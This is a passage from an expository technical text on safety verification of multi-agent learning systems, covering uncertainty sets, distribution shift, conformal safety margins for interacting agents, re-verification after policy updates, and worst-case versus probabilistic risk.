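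The same calculation can reveal a wrong model. If data from the third position put θ₂ between 0.5 and 0.6, no pair of reliabilities would fit all three results, a contradiction that separate intervals would not reveal. When the model is right, the probability of finding no pair that fits is at most δ, so finding none is evidence against the model.

The exact worst case is hard to compute because the same reliabilities apply everywhere. Suilen and colleagues describe such problems as a game against "nature", which picks the worst probabilities in the set. They call the set rectangular if nature's choice for one state and action doesn't restrict its choice for another. Schnitzer and colleagues make the problem rectangular by letting nature use different reliabilities at different positions. This can only make the worst case worse, so the bound remains sound. In their tests with 100,000 sampled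 runs and 99.9 per cent confidence, the connected sets gave substantially tighter results than separate intervals. The tested policies were computed from the models, but the theorem holds for any fixed policy, including a neural one.

### When deployment differs from the data

The confidence level assumes that the data come from the environment where the agents will operate. *When Environments Shift* (2026) lists changes in traffic density, visibility and social norms as reasons a guarantee for the training data may no longer hold.

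One remedy is to test again after deployment. *Statistically Assuring Safety of Control Systems using Ensembles of Safety Filters* (2025) draws N independent starting states from the deployment distribution, counts the k runs that fail, and models the unknown probability of a safe run with a Beta(N − k, k + 1) distribution. If none of 459 runs fails, this gives the same result as in the previous section. If one run fails, the same result requires 662 runs in total.

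Another remedy is to allow for a limited amount of change. *Distributionally Robust Predictive Runtime Verification under Spatio-Temporal Logic Specifications* (2025) assumes, for multi-agent systems, that the training and deployment distributions are at most a distance ε apart. If that distance is total variation, the probability of any event differs by at most ε between the two. With an ε of 0.05, a failure rate of 1 per cent in training can rise to at most 6 per cent in deployment. According to the paper, ε is often not known exactly beforehand, so the engineer has to justify the choice of ε instead of the original probabilities.

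### When the other agents react

The agents can cause the shift themselves. *Who Moved My Distribution?* (Binny and Dixit, 2025) studies vehicles that predict each other's movements with neural networks and plan around the predictions. The paper uses conformal prediction to choose a safety margin. The method records the largest prediction error in each of, say, 1,000 runs and takes the 901st smallest of these errors as the margin. In a new run from the same distribution, the error stays within the margin with probability at least 90 per cent.

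But a vehicle that keeps a wider margin drives differently and the others respond, so the recorded prediction errors no longer describe what happens. In a test with three vehicles and a target of at most 10 per cent, 40.4 per cent of the actual positions fell outside the margin. With two vehicles and a target of 15 per cent, only 0.3 per cent did, and the excessive caution led to deadlocks. Repeatedly retraining the predictor and recalculating the margin brought these shares to 7.1 and 4.1 per cent. These vehicles choose their actions by optimisation rather than with trained policy networks, but the problem doesn't depend on how they choose.

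*Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates* (Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues, 2025) bounds how far a change in the car's plan can move a pedestrian, and adds this distance to the margin before changing the plan. The pedestrian then stayed within the margin at the target rate of 90 per cent. When the researchers recalculated the margin without this distance, the rate fell to nearly zero in the early rounds.

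They also tested quadcopters with learned policies. There the starting margin r was 8 metres, the first measured margin q was 1.31 metres, and the sensitivity κ was 0.6. The new margin was

(q + κr)/(1 + κ) = (1.31 + 4.8)/1.6 = 3.82 metres.

Later rounds reduced it to about 1 metre. Every method avoided collisions in this test, even without the allowance, because the other quadcopters had trained together and all avoided collisions. Their behaviour therefore varied little when the margin changed.

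The guarantee applies to each round separately, with 95 per cent confidence. Over 20 rounds, the 5 per cent chances of error add up to 100 per cent, so the union bound doesn't guarantee that all the rounds meet the target. The theorem that the margins settle requires κ to be below 1/3, so it doesn't cover the quadcopter test.

### Policies that keep learning

A proof about fixed policies covers one particular set of weights. If any agent keeps learning, its next update produces a different closed-loop system. Even a tiny update can change an agent's action. A network that scores waiting at 0.501 and entering at 0.499 will wait, but if an update lowers the first score and raises the second by 0.002 each, it will enter. The proof also no longer applies if only robot 2 learns, because it showed that robot 1's actions were safe in combination with robot 2's old ones.

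Some proofs still hold after certain updates to a learning agent. If the verifier allowed the agent every available action, the proof covers anything the agent learns to do with those actions. If the verifier allowed only a set of actions in each state, the proof covers every new network that chooses only from those sets. Confirming that a network does so requires checking only single decisions, and no check is needed if a shield blocks all other actions.

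In other cases, the engineer can keep the old invariant or certificate and check whether it still works with the new weights. This is easier than finding a new one, but a failed check leaves the new policy unverified. Updates should therefore wait until the check succeeds.

### Choosing a model for each source of uncertainty

Most systems have more than one kind of uncertainty. Bacci (2022), in *Formal verification of deep reinforcement learning agents*, distinguishes between noisy sensors, faulty actuators and random policies, and uses both probabilistic and non-probabilistic analysis. The choice between the two analyses depends on what the engineer knows about each source of uncertainty.

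An adversary's actions belong in a non-deterministic model, or in a game if the agents randomise. Frequencies from past attacks are of little use, since attackers can adapt. The set of possible attacks needs a limit, because no team can work if the attacker can block every message forever. A useful proof might cover an attacker who can block at most two messages per step.

A stochastic model with probability intervals instead of exact probabilities suits random faults whose rates have been measured. The engineer should also measure how often faults occur together, or else assume nothing about how they depend on each other. Modelling these faults as unrestricted non-deterministic choices would discard the data, and the verdict would usually be "unsafe" because all components could fail at once.

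Unknown human behaviour is harder to handle. If a pedestrian may step in front of a moving car at any time, no policy can rule out a collision, which is why Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues reject worst-case control as overly conservative. Statistics from other roads are unreliable because people react to the car. The best starting point is a set of possible behaviours based on physical limits, such as a maximum walking speed. Probabilities are reasonable only if the data come from encounters with the policy the car will use.

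Rare events over long operation need a stochastic model and a stated time limit. Marzari and colleagues warn that worst-case methods either miss these events or exaggerate them. A sound method can miss them only if its model omits them, but exaggeration is hard to avoid because a set model treats a one-in-a-million fault like any other outcome. Data for the stochastic model is hard to get because confirming a rate that low takes millions of independent steps without a fault.

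### Worst-case proof or quantified risk?

A worst-case proof assumes less than a probabilistic one. It covers dependent failures, changing conditions and opponents who react, provided the model includes their possible actions. If an engineer can only guess the probabilities, adding them to the model gains nothing.

Defenders of quantified risk can reply that worst-case proofs often rest on an unstated judgement about probability. Someone has to decide what the set includes, and an engineer who leaves out winds above 100 kilometres per hour has judged them rare enough to ignore. Cutting off Gaussian noise at four standard deviations is the same kind of decision, but it comes with a figure of 6 per cent that others can criticise.

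Quantifying risk is useful because some failures are unavoidable. On the slippery ice of *Frozen Lake*, a worst-case verifier rejects even the best policy, so it can't help an engineer choose among policies.

Small probabilities often depend on independence assumptions that nobody has tested. If a pilot accelerates the wrong way with probability 0.2, independently at each of ten steps, the probability of ten wrong responses is about one in ten million. But if one pilot in a hundred misreads the display and keeps making the same mistake, that probability is at least one in a hundred, or about 100,000 times as high.

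A mixed model can meet this objection and still bound the collision probability. The engineer estimates an upper limit for the share of pilots who misread the display, say 1 per cent, and models those pilots' behaviour as non-deterministic. If the collision probability with attentive pilots is at most 0.1 per cent, the total is at most 1.1 per cent. This bound holds however a confused pilot's mistakes are related to each other, but depends on the 1 per cent estimate and the model of attentive pilots.
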